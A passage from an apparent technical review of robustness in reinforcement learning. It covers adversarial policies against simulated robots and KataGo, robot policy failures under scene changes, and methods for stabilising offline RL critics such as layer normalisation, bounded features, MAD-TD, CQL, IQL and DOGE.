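To check whether the runner was reacting to the blocker's posture, the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observation with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the fallen blocker. Against a normal blocker, it lost 78% of games, up from 47% when it could see the blocker's position. The runner therefore already had the skill it needed to beat the fallen blocker, which was to keep running, but observing the strange posture disrupted that skill.

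Unfamiliarity alone did not cause the failure. A blocker that exerts no torque and one that moves at random must also be unfamiliar to the runner, but each won less than 1% of games. In a penalty shoot-out, such opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so that victim was less robust. For most of the victims, as with the untrained weights earlier, departures from the data did much harm only when they were found by search.

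Gleave and colleagues also recorded the 128 hidden activations of each victim's network. They fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussians to the activations produced by a normal opponent and used it to measure how probable other activations were. The adversary's activations were the least probable, and they varied more from step to step than those in normal play. But the random opponent's were only slightly more probable, even though it almost never won at You Shall Not Pass. In a sumo game between humanoids, even other normal opponents produced activations as improbable as the random opponent's. Improbable activations are a sign of unfamiliar input, but they predict policy failure poorly, which is a problem for any alarm that relies on them.

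The adversary is more limited in the sumo game, because it loses if it falls. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and won 88% of games against one victim but only 62% and 45% against two others, where normal opponents won more often. The attack was much weaker when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is safer when the adversary controls fewer of the victim's inputs. The adversary controls 15 joint positions as a four-legged robot and 24 as a humanoid. This evidence is inconclusive, because a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

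Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When the extra training also included normal blockers, the runner kept most of its ordinary skill, though a normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 48% to 57%. A second adversary, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first. It lay flat and tripped the runner, which is closer to ordinary blocking than to confusing an opponent. The extra training may therefore have removed the original weakness but left a different one.

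### Rings of stones in Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent more skilled than the robots in these games would resist such attacks. The target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches.

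Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to its weights or gradients. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then blocked early passes and trained a second adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it.

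This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which the researchers estimate is already far stronger than any human. It won 82% of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits and 72% of 50 games against ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Amateur players can beat the adversary, so it does not win by playing Go well.

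The tree search applies the rules exactly, but it relies on the network to evaluate the positions where it stops, so it can't correct the network's error when a capture lies beyond the explored moves. For most of a lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The network's activations were similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels diverged sharply at the 26th.

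One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. The unmodified adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs.

Self-play can correct a wrong value estimate if the games reach positions that test it. In Go, the same network plays both sides. Because it underestimates how vulnerable a ring of stones is to capture, neither side steers the game towards capturing one, and the games contain few examples that could correct the error.

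### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which an attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later network with 32 visits. After further training against that network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again using rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds to expose KataGo to many different attacks. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which fails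 on large rings.

The researchers trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | Attack | Visits by the defender | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
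| Nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Long ring, with many stones left open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's result rules out the convolutional network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, but they didn't train a comparable program without it. A general weakness of deep networks could also explain their results.

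More search weakens some of these attacks. The long-ring adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and the attack that wins two stones also became less effective as the defender searched more. A comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go* suggests that these two attacks delay the damage until it is too far ahead for the network to predict. That would explain why search helps, but it does less to explain the ring attacks that still won at 65,536 visits.

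The defences increased the computing needed to find attacks, and defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which does not need to train an opponent to search for situations in which a policy fails.

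Leading players still appear to know about the weakness. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, quotes the former world champion Ke Jie as saying that a person can beat top Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. He said this on a livestream and did not present a test of a particular program. In ordinary play, humans need the handicap instead. A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone advantage, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

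### Off the manifold, or merely rare?

The fallen blocker's own torques produced its postures, so they are reachable, but they may still lie off the data manifold. Normal opponents stand, run and kick, so their joint positions probably stay near a thin surface in the space of possible postures. This is a guess, because Gleave and colleagues measured the victims' activations rather than distances in input space.

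The question is harder to state for Go because each of the 361 points is empty, black or white. There are no small steps, so tangent and normal directions lose their usual meaning. A ring position can be reached by legal moves and has a correct outcome under best play, but it is out-of-distribution because self-play seldom produces it. Wang and colleagues describe an attack by other researchers that is closer to a corrupted observation. It adds two stones to the board, and since KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, the altered history implies that KataGo has just chosen a seemingly poor move.

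A network can learn the true value of a reachable position from more experience, but not that of an impossible one. If ring positions are reachable but rare, adding them to the training games should solve the problem.

So far, further training has solved only part of the problem. Adding very few games to KataGo's training was enough to stop the original attack, but attacks using other rings still worked. Human players find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, yet what KataGo learned from one carried over only partly to the next. According to a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo may have nearly the right concept, with one or two faults that training can remove, or it may have so many faults that someone can always train a new attack. The nine-round experiment points towards many faults, at least with present training methods. Nine rounds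 are too few to show that new attacks can always be found, and there is some hope that they will run out because they have become harder to train.

### Robots in changed scenes

Robots that act on camera images encounter unfamiliar inputs even without an adversary. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and output movements. Most learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so they have no critic whose errors they could exploit, but they have the same difficulty with inputs missing from their training data.

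*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten of these policies on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. It varied the camera, the arm's starting pose, the instruction's wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and the layout of objects. The standard test has 10,030 variants, and a policy trained only on the original scenes attempts each variant once (*DIVA*, 2026).

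The table gives success rates in percent for three policies from the original study and for ABot-M0, which *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated in October 2026:

| Policy | Original scenes | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise | Camera | Starting pose | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 |
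| π₀ | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 79.1 |

*RoboSeed* cautions that the categories differ in difficulty. The score for camera changes may be lower than the score for lighting changes partly because the camera changes are larger, just as a measure of sensitivity depends on the scale of the inputs.

Changes to lighting, background, sensor noise or the camera do not move the objects or the arm. The original movement would still succeed, so a failure is a perception error. In training, one can pair the altered image with the recorded action. If the target is in a different place, the arm has to move differently, and the policy needs either new demonstrations or an ability to adapt the old ones.

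Moving the camera is by far the most damaging of the purely visual changes. One policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost at most 1.6 points under changes of lighting, background and sensor noise, but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. The viewpoint is fixed in the original scenes, so the network can't learn from them how its output should vary with viewpoint, just as it can't learn how to respond to contact sensors that always read zero. The policy has to convert positions in the image into movements of the arm, and a conversion learned from one viewpoint is wrong from another.

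The robot's wrist camera helps because the test moves only the external camera, so part of the input stays familiar. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell almost to zero, but three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts when only the external view was black. Some of these policies' apparent tolerance of poor lighting therefore comes from the wrist camera, which the lighting change hardly affects.

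Some variants in the layout category add distracting objects and leave the target in place, while others move the target. For five of the ten policies, distracting objects reduced success only slightly, but moving the target reduced it greatly. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised where targets usually are. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* likewise attributes its policy's 21-point loss under layout changes to movements that don't adapt to new positions.

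A new starting pose combines both problems. The arm has to take a different path at first, and the image from a wrist camera also changes. A policy that succeeds from new starting poses may still fail when objects are displaced. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 96.2% of attempts from new starting poses but only 58.4% with new layouts, whereas ABot-M0 did better with new layouts than with new poses.

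It is unclear which part of a system makes it robust. *StarVLA-α* (2026) attributes its policy's good results under changes of wording, lighting, background and layout to a strong pretrained vision-language model, but the systems it compares also differ in other ways. Reinforcement learning after imitation does not seem to help much by itself. RIPT-VLA, which adds this stage, scored within three points of OpenVLA-OFT on every kind of change.

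A policy can also score well while ignoring part of its input. Most policies performed fairly well on reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues tried removing the instruction. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without it. When they then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

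## Changing how the critic generalises

A critic's values can diverge when an update at a recorded action raises the value of an unseen action even more. Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions prevents this, but it can stop the policy from finding better ones. Other remedies change the critic without constraining the policy, by normalising the critic's hidden layers, limiting the size of its features and weights, or training it on a learned model's predictions of what the policy's own actions would do.

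### Layer normalisation

A hidden layer with d units computes d weighted sums of its inputs, which form a vector z. Layer normalisation subtracts their mean z̄ from each sum and rescales the result to a fixed length before the ReLU:

ψ(z) = √d (z − z̄) / ‖z − z̄‖

For example, normalisation changes the sums of four units from 3, 1, −1 and −3 to 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Multiplying all four sums by ten first gives the same result. The output of a normalised critic therefore levels off along a straight line away from its data, while that of an ordinary ReLU critic grows linearly.

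After the ReLU, the vector has length at most √d, where d is the number of units. If the output layer has weights w and a constant term b, the critic's value can differ from b by at most √d‖w‖. With 256 units and ‖w‖ = 5, the difference is at most 80 for any input. Training can raise this limit by increasing ‖w‖.

Layer normalisation also changes how updates spread. In the two-layer network where Yue and colleagues had found a 4.5-fold effect on a distant point, adding it made an update's effect largest at the updated point and weaker with distance. They also show that the kernel between an input x and λx grows in proportion to λ in an ordinary two-layer network but stays below a constant in a normalised one. That constant could still be large enough for errors to grow, so layer normalisation makes divergence less likely but does not rule it out.

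Yue and colleagues tested the method on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. They added layer normalisation to the critic of diffusion Q-learning, an offline algorithm, and trained the policy more often on successful trajectories. With both changes, the algorithm averaged 80.8 out of 100 over six mazes, compared with 77.2 for the best earlier method. Without the second change, it averaged 73.1, which is below the earlier record but far above the 29.6 of ordinary diffusion Q-learning. This last comparison is imperfect because the two algorithms ran on different code.

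Layer normalisation also helped greatly when data were scarce. The researchers kept a random 1% of the steps in nine locomotion datasets, so the next step was almost always missing, and most targets relied on states whose values the critic had never trained on. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which penalises high values at unseen actions, scored about 50 points in total, compared with about 900 for an expert. Layer normalisation raised CQL's score to about 300. It also raised the score of an algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions from 70 to 228. With the full datasets, normalisation made little difference.

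It matters which layers the normalisation covers. On one of the two largest mazes, normalising all three hidden layers gave a score of 72.7, compared with 17.8 for only the last layer and 0 for only the first two. On the other, every arrangement worked about equally well.

Layer normalisation does much less to limit steep slopes close to the data. It divides by ‖z − z̄‖, so it magnifies small differences between a layer's sums when they are nearly equal. If the four sums were 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, the layer would be a hundred times as sensitive to a change in any of them. Layer normalisation also doesn't train the frozen first-layer weights, such as those on a sensor that always reads zero.

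### Weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation

Yue and colleagues compared layer normalisation with other common regularisers on a walker dataset, without a target network. Weight decay (L2 regularisation) and dropout, which switches off random units during training, did little to prevent divergence. Weight normalisation, which controls the length of the output layer's weights, reduced it clearly. Batch normalisation worked at first, but the largest eigenvalue later rose and the values oscillated. The scores on the two largest mazes follow a similar pattern:

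| Critic in diffusion Q-learning | Large maze, "play" data | Large maze, "diverse" data |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Batch normalisation | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Weight normalisation | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| Layer normalisation | 72.7 | 66.5 |

In Hussing and colleagues' test, which made many updates on 1,000 random steps, weight decay and dropout did somewhat better, reducing the divergence but not by enough. Weight decay also shrinks weights that the critic needs to represent large true values, and both methods need tuning for each task.

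Batch normalisation rescales each unit by its mean and variance over a batch, so the output for one input depends on the others in the batch. Recorded actions and the policy's actions have different statistics, so the critic may give the same state-action pair a different value in each batch. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that when the policy learns from the critic, training is stable if the critic uses stored averages of these statistics and much worse if it uses the statistics of the policy's own actions. However, stored averages did poorly on one four-legged running task with a small replay buffer.

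A simpler solution is to put the recorded pairs and the pairs from the targets into one batch, so that batch normalisation uses the same statistics for both. Several recent algorithms do this, and some of the strongest critics now use batch normalisation. Its poor results in the maze experiments were therefore due more to how the critic used it than to the method.

### Bounded features and weights

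A critic's last hidden layer produces a list of features, φ(s, a), and the output layer takes a weighted sum of them. Hussing and colleagues divided the features by their length:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) / ‖φ(s, a)‖

The change takes one line of code and limits the value's magnitude to at most ‖w‖, because earlier layers then determine only the direction of the features and the output weights set the scale.

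With it, the values no longer diverged in the 1,000-step test. They settled at about a tenth of the undiscounted return, which is roughly right for 1,000-step episodes and γ = 0.99, and the agent began to improve as soon as normal training resumed. The researchers also found more evidence that the optimizer contributes to divergence. In networks with a smoother activation function than ReLU, divergence almost disappeared under gradient descent with momentum but grew worse under RMSProp, which, like Adam, scales each step by a running average of squared gradients.

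The usual remedy for divergence at high update ratios had been to periodically reset the networks to random weights and retrain them on the replay buffer. Across 15 simulated control tasks, bounded features with 8 updates per step did about as well on average as resets with 32. On tasks with a simulated dog, agents with resets did no better than a random policy, while the agent with bounded features performed very well on all of them, even with one update per step. This suggests that diverging values had been a major obstacle.

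Performance still fell slightly between 8 and 32 updates per step. Resetting only the policy network restored much of the lost performance, so the critic was not the sole cause. On a hopping task, an agent with one critic did better than one that used the lower of two critics' estimates, probably because the lower estimate was too pessimistic. But training with a single critic was unstable on some other tasks.

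Normalising features does not stop the weights from growing. *V-Simba* (2026) explains that multiplying a normalised layer's weights by c leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by c. If the weights grow tenfold, a plain gradient step is a tenth as large, and the relative change in the weights is a hundredth as large. As the weights grow, the layer gradually stops learning. For control from camera images, *V-Simba* found that an L2 penalty was enough to prevent this growth.

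SimbaV2 (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*) uses stricter limits. It rescales each weight vector to length 1 after every update and keeps the features at length 1 throughout the network. It also limits the input by standardising the observation, appending the constant 3 and dividing the resulting vector by its length. For example, a single standardised reading of 1 becomes (0.32, 0.95). If a unit error changes that reading to 57, the input becomes (0.999, 0.05), which is still wrong but no longer large.

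SimbaV2's critic predicts a probability for each return in a fixed list, and its value estimate is the average of those returns weighted by their probabilities. The estimate therefore stays within the list's range for any input, however long training lasts. The algorithm scales rewards so that returns fit within this range.

Across 57 simulated control tasks, SimbaV2 averaged a normalised score of 0.892 with two updates per step, compared with 0.780 for its predecessor, Simba, which uses layer normalisation and weight decay. With eight updates, the scores were 0.911 and 0.818. SimbaV2 needed no resets, and adding them made it slightly worse. With two updates, leaving the input at its original length reduced SimbaV2's score to 0.809, and replacing the critic that uses a list of returns with an ordinary squared-error critic reduced it to 0.846.

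A fixed range was not enough by itself. Lee and colleagues tested a version with the list of returns and the reward scaling but without the limits on features and weights, and it did not benefit from more updates. They attribute SimbaV2's success to steadier optimisation as the data change. Their scores measure agents' performance, so they are only indirect evidence that the critic became more accurate at unseen actions.

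### Results from 2026

*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined batch normalisation, bounded features, unit-length weights and a fixed list of returns. It made only two updates for every 1,024 new steps from parallel simulators, and compensated with larger networks and batches. On tasks with a single simulator, where it made one update per step, it outperformed SimbaV2 and TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans with a learned model.

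With FlashSAC, a humanoid robot needed about 20 minutes of training in simulation to walk on real flat ground. With PPO, a widely used algorithm that discards old data, it needed three hours. Learning to climb stairs took about 4 hours with FlashSAC and about 20 with PPO. The researchers built up the critic one component at a time and found that each addition made optimisation better conditioned. Unit-length weights alone improved performance only modestly, but they helped when data were limited.

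Limits on the weights can also hurt performance. *WarpSAC* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on FlashSAC with small and large amounts of data. In ordinary simulators, the agent with unit-length weights finished highest on three of the four tasks shown. In massively parallel simulators, removing the constraint usually gave equal or better results, with the largest gains for small networks. When the data has broad coverage, the critic needs to extrapolate less, and the limits mainly restrict how well it can fit the data.

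WarpSAC improves on FlashSAC by 4.5% overall in ordinary simulators and 23.1% in parallel ones, but neither figure measures this effect. The version for ordinary simulators keeps all of FlashSAC's limits and differs only in sampling recent data more often. The version for parallel simulators also samples this way, but removes both the weight constraint and the second critic.

Bounding a network's weights does not guarantee that its output changes gradually with its input. In a network without normalisation layers, the product of the weight matrices' norms is an upper limit on the change in output per unit change in input. A matrix of 512 unit-length weight vectors can have a norm of up to √512, or about 22.6, so the limit for six such layers can be as high as 134 million.

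### Stable critics can still be wrong

A critic with bounded values can still rank actions wrongly. Voelcker and colleagues looked for such errors in their simulated dog's critic, which already had bounded features and used the lower of two estimates. They set aside 5% of the transitions for testing.

At regular intervals, they measured the critic's loss on these held-out transitions. They then reset the simulator to each stored state, took the current policy's preferred action, and measured the loss on the resulting transition. The states were the same in both tests, so only the actions and their consequences differed. The loss was higher on held-out transitions than on the training data, and much higher still on the current policy's actions. Testing only on held-out transitions would have missed most of this increase, because their actions came from the same older policies as the training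 data.

The researchers also show why old actions can make training unstable, using a critic with fixed features. Let Dᵢ record how often an old policy i visited each state-action pair, and let P contain the probabilities of the next states. Πᵢ and Π contain the action probabilities of the old policy and the current one. Training is stable if the matrix on the left is positive definite:

Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠ) = Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠᵢ) + γ Σ DᵢP(Πᵢ − Π)

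The first sum on the right is always positive definite. The last sum is not guaranteed to be, but it vanishes if the old policies match the current one. A network that learns its own features may generalise well enough to remain stable anyway. The dog's critic did not diverge, but it was still inaccurate at the actions that mattered most.

### Training on the policy's own actions

Taking the current policy's action in every stored state would require a simulator that can be reset to any of those states. MAD-TD, a method by Voelcker and colleagues, uses a learned world model instead. It draws a batch of 512 records from the replay buffer. For about 5% of them, it keeps the state s, replaces the recorded action with π(s), and uses the model to predict the reward and next state. The critic then trains on the mixed batch as usual.

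Every prediction starts from a real state and normally covers a single step, so the model's errors have little chance to build up. Policy training also favours actions that the critic overrates, rather than actions that the model gets wrong. The model's errors should therefore be less biased towards high values, at least while its predictions make up a small part of the training data.

With this 5% of model-generated data, the loss on the current policy's actions fell to about the same level as the loss on held-out transitions, and the overestimation early in training disappeared. On the dog tasks, extra updates had previously left performance unchanged or made it worse, but with model data it improved or held steady up to 16 updates per step. Adding resets improved performance very little. The version without model data still used the world model to learn its features, so the comparison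 isolates the effect of the generated transitions.

The choice of action was essential. With the same amount of model data but random actions, performance fell to about the level reached without model data. A random action is usually far from the one the policy prefers, so it does little to correct the value of the preferred action. SynthER, which generates more data resembling the replay buffer, failed on most of the dog and humanoid tasks, and its values diverged. Because SynthER also uses a different critic, the random-action test is the stronger evidence.

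Increasing the share of model data well beyond 5% did not clearly help, and very large shares reduced performance, probably because the agent began to exploit errors in the model. Smaller models also gave worse results, although a model with 64 units per layer still helped somewhat.

Voelcker and colleagues also tested the critic directly for false peaks close to the policy's action. Holding the state fixed, they used projected gradient steps to search the neighbourhood of π(s) for the action ã that changed the critic's value most, and recorded

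|Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, ã)|

They did this on three humanoid tasks with one update per step. Without model data, the difference was larger throughout training on the running task, and in the middle of training on the standing and walking tasks. This fits the idea that model data smooth out false peaks, but the test cannot distinguish false slopes from real ones, because a small change in torque may really affect the return. The critics trained without model data also tended to have inflated values, which could enlarge the differences even if the shape of the critic were the same. Dividing the differences by the typical spread of the values, or simulating the true return of ã, would make the test more informative.

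Closing the gap in loss does not prove that the values are correct, because the loss compares Q(s, a) with a target that contains another of the critic's estimates. The loss can be low even when both estimates are wrong, as long as they are consistent. Checking the critic's accuracy requires comparing its values with simulated returns.

### Choosing a remedy

Layer normalisation is a sensible default, particularly for a small offline dataset. It adds little computation and changed the results only slightly when data were plentiful. It should cover every hidden layer.

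Bounded features and weights are worth adding if the critic's value estimates still climb, or if the agent makes many updates per step. A fixed list of possible returns limits these estimates most firmly, but its range has to contain the true returns, so the rewards need scaling. When thousands of parallel simulators supply the data, it makes sense to test the agent without the weight constraint, as Wu and colleagues recommend.

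Model-generated data address a different problem, stable but wrong values at the policy's own actions. The reset test can detect this before anyone builds a world model. On a physical robot, which can rarely be reset to a stored state, one can instead measure the critic's loss on new transitions from the current policy before training on them. However, a high loss may come from unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions, and MAD-TD can correct only the errors from unfamiliar actions, because it generates data from states already in the buffer.

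MAD-TD is the most demanding of these methods, since it has to train a world model alongside the agent and needs that model to be accurate. It did worse than a simpler method on some easy tasks and learned slowly on tasks where rewards were hard to find. It also does not replace bounded features, which its critic already has.

On seven difficult dog and humanoid tasks, Lee and colleagues report average scores of 0.769 for SimbaV2 with eight updates per step and 0.708 for MAD-TD, but the confidence intervals overlap, so neither clearly performs better. The scores also don't measure which critic is more accurate. Voelcker and colleagues tested MAD-TD only on agents that kept collecting data, so new experience could correct both the world model and the critic. An offline agent would have to rely on what the model learned from the original dataset.

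## Keeping actions close to the data

An offline agent cannot try the actions that its critic overrates, so many offline algorithms restrict which actions the policy may choose or the critic may evaluate. This makes overrated actions less likely to enter the critic's targets. The main difficulty is deciding which actions count as close to the data.

### Generating candidates from a model of the data

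Fujimoto and colleagues proposed an early remedy for extrapolation error, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). It trains a generative model G on the dataset to produce, for a given state, actions like those recorded in similar states. The policy samples n candidates aᵢ from G(s), adjusts each one slightly, and picks the adjusted candidate with the highest value:

π(s) = argmax Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ))

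The adjustment ξ comes from a small network that learns to increase Q, but it can change each component of the action by at most Φ. BCQ imitates the data when there is one candidate and Φ = 0, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when there are very many candidates and Φ is as wide as the permitted range.

The target uses the same kind of candidates at the next state, and two critics:

y = r + γ maxᵢ [λ min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − λ) max(Q₁, Q₂)]

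A λ close to 1 gives most of the weight to the lower estimate, so candidates on which the critics disagree count for less.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the three kinds of dataset on which DDPG had failed. The first contained all the experience from a million steps of a DDPG agent acting with heavy exploration noise. For the second, the offline agent trained alongside an active DDPG agent and learned from the same growing buffer. The third contained a million steps from a trained expert. BCQ matched or outperformed the agent that had collected the data on all three, and its value estimates stayed stable. On the expert's data, only plain imitation did better than BCQ.

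Another dataset contained 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. Plain imitation and standard reinforcement learning both did poorly on these data, while BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy expert. The data included both good and bad actions, and the critic could assign higher values to the good ones.

In finite, deterministic environments, Q-learning restricted to recorded actions provably does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any recorded state. The neural version has no such guarantee, because G can generate actions that are not in the data.

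### Lowering the values of other actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free and changes the critic's loss. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes learning values that are deliberately too low, as a lower bound on the true ones. In the form that Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, give, the loss is

α (average Q at the policy's actions − average Q at the recorded actions) + squared TD error

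where both averages are over states in the dataset. In the earlier example with three actions, the critic rated an unseen action at 13 and the recorded one at 10. As long as the policy prefers the unseen action, the first term pushes its value down and the recorded action's value up. Once the policy switches to the recorded action, the two averages are equal and the push stops.

In practice, the policy usually keeps sampling some unseen actions, so CQL keeps pushing their values down. Choi and Xu point out that nothing limits how far these values fall. In their example with two-dimensional actions, CQL's values and slopes became several orders of magnitude larger than those of other methods. Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) adds a floor by replacing Q(s, a) in the first average with the larger of Q(s, a) and the value of a reference policy at s.

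Using rewards from several recorded steps in the target can also reduce excessive pessimism, because less of the target then depends on the critic's own estimates. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines such targets with CQL's approach. The resulting values lie closer to those of the policy that collected the data, and the algorithm outperformed methods with one-step targets on the D4RL datasets.

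Pessimism can also affect the choice of action in the target. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the policy's action and take a short step in the direction that increases a lower bound on Q fastest. The bound is the mean of two critics minus β times half the gap between them. Zhang et al. use β = 1, which makes the bound equal to the lower of the two estimates, so the step still follows a critic's gradient and offers little protection where both critics make the same mistake.

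### Learning only from recorded actions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) goes further and trains the critic without evaluating any unseen action. The algorithm, IQL, adds a second network, V(s), which estimates what the better recorded actions at s are worth. The Q-function's target is r + γV(s′), and V minimises

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

over the recorded pairs. The term 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, a recorded action worth more than V counts nine times as much as one worth less, which pulls V towards the best recorded actions.

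Suppose half the recorded actions at a state are worth 10 and half are worth 4. Their mean is 7, but V settles where 0.9(10 − V) = 0.1(V − 4), which gives 9.4. This is close to the maximum, and the algorithm reaches it without searching over actions. But if only 1% of the recorded actions are worth 10, V is 4.5. A higher τ would raise V but also make it more sensitive to individual errors in Q.

The policy learns separately, usually by advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which maximises the average of

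exp(α(Q(s, a) − V(s))) log π(a | s)

over the recorded pairs. This is imitation that gives better actions more weight. With α = 1, an action worth 2 more than V counts 7.4 times as much as one worth exactly V. The policy network can still produce unseen actions by blending recorded ones, but their values never enter the critic's targets.

### Limiting the distance

TD3+BC, a simple alternative, adds an imitation term to TD3, a refined version of DDPG with two critics. For an action with k components, the policy minimises

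−αQ(s, π(s)) + ‖π(s) − a‖² / k

where a is the recorded action and Q is rescaled to a standard size. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, show that, with a fixed critic, this amounts to penalising the distance from the average recorded action at each state. That average may itself lie off the data manifold. If half the drivers in a dataset steer around an obstacle at −0.5 and half at +0.5, the average is 0, which leads straight into it.

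In *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) argue that an algorithm should allow unseen actions where the critic generalises well. They trained critics on a simple walk along a line, with datasets that covered different parts of the state-action space. The critics' errors were small inside or just outside the data's convex hull (the smallest region that contains the data and the straight line between any two points in the region) and larger further out.

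They also prove a bound for very wide networks. If an unseen input lies at distance d from the nearest recorded one, the critic's outputs at the two differ by at most C(√(md) + 2d), where m is the length of the shorter input and C is a constant. This limits how far the critic's output can move but not its error, because the true value may change more. The square root also rises very steeply near zero, so the bound allows steep slopes close to the data.

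The DOGE algorithm trains a network g(s, â) to predict the distance from a random action â to the recorded action at s. The best prediction is the average distance from â to the actions recorded at s. The policy maximises Q while keeping the average of g below a threshold G, normally the average of g over the dataset.

In the steering example, g is 0.5 at both recorded actions and everywhere between them, so DOGE's constraint doesn't discourage driving into the obstacle. The critic might not either, because it would be interpolating between two good values. Whether critics interpolate well therefore depends on the environment as well as the network, and it is safest to assume they do where values change smoothly.

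On the D4RL datasets it worked well. The table gives total scores, where 100 per dataset roughly matches an expert in locomotion and means reaching the goal every time in AntMaze:

| Algorithm | 12 locomotion datasets | 6 AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 698.5 | 145.9 |
| CQL | 726.1 | 297.7 |
| IQL | 717.4 | 389.0 |
| DOGE | 768.6 | 403.3 |

DOGE's lead over IQL in AntMaze is small compared with the variation between runs. Deleting two small patches of data on the route to the goal tested interpolation more directly. TD3+BC, CQL and IQL did much worse, while DOGE remained competitive. Tightening DOGE's threshold to the 30% quantile of distances hurt performance, but loosening it did relatively little harm.

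### Frictional Q-Learning

A distance limit treats all directions alike, although the data usually constrain the critic much better along the manifold than perpendicular to it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Frictional Q-Learning*, build this difference into a successor to BCQ. They treat the actions recorded at a state as a surface in the space of actions, with a unit tangent t and a unit normal n. A change of action in between the two has direction

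u = t cos θ + n sin θ

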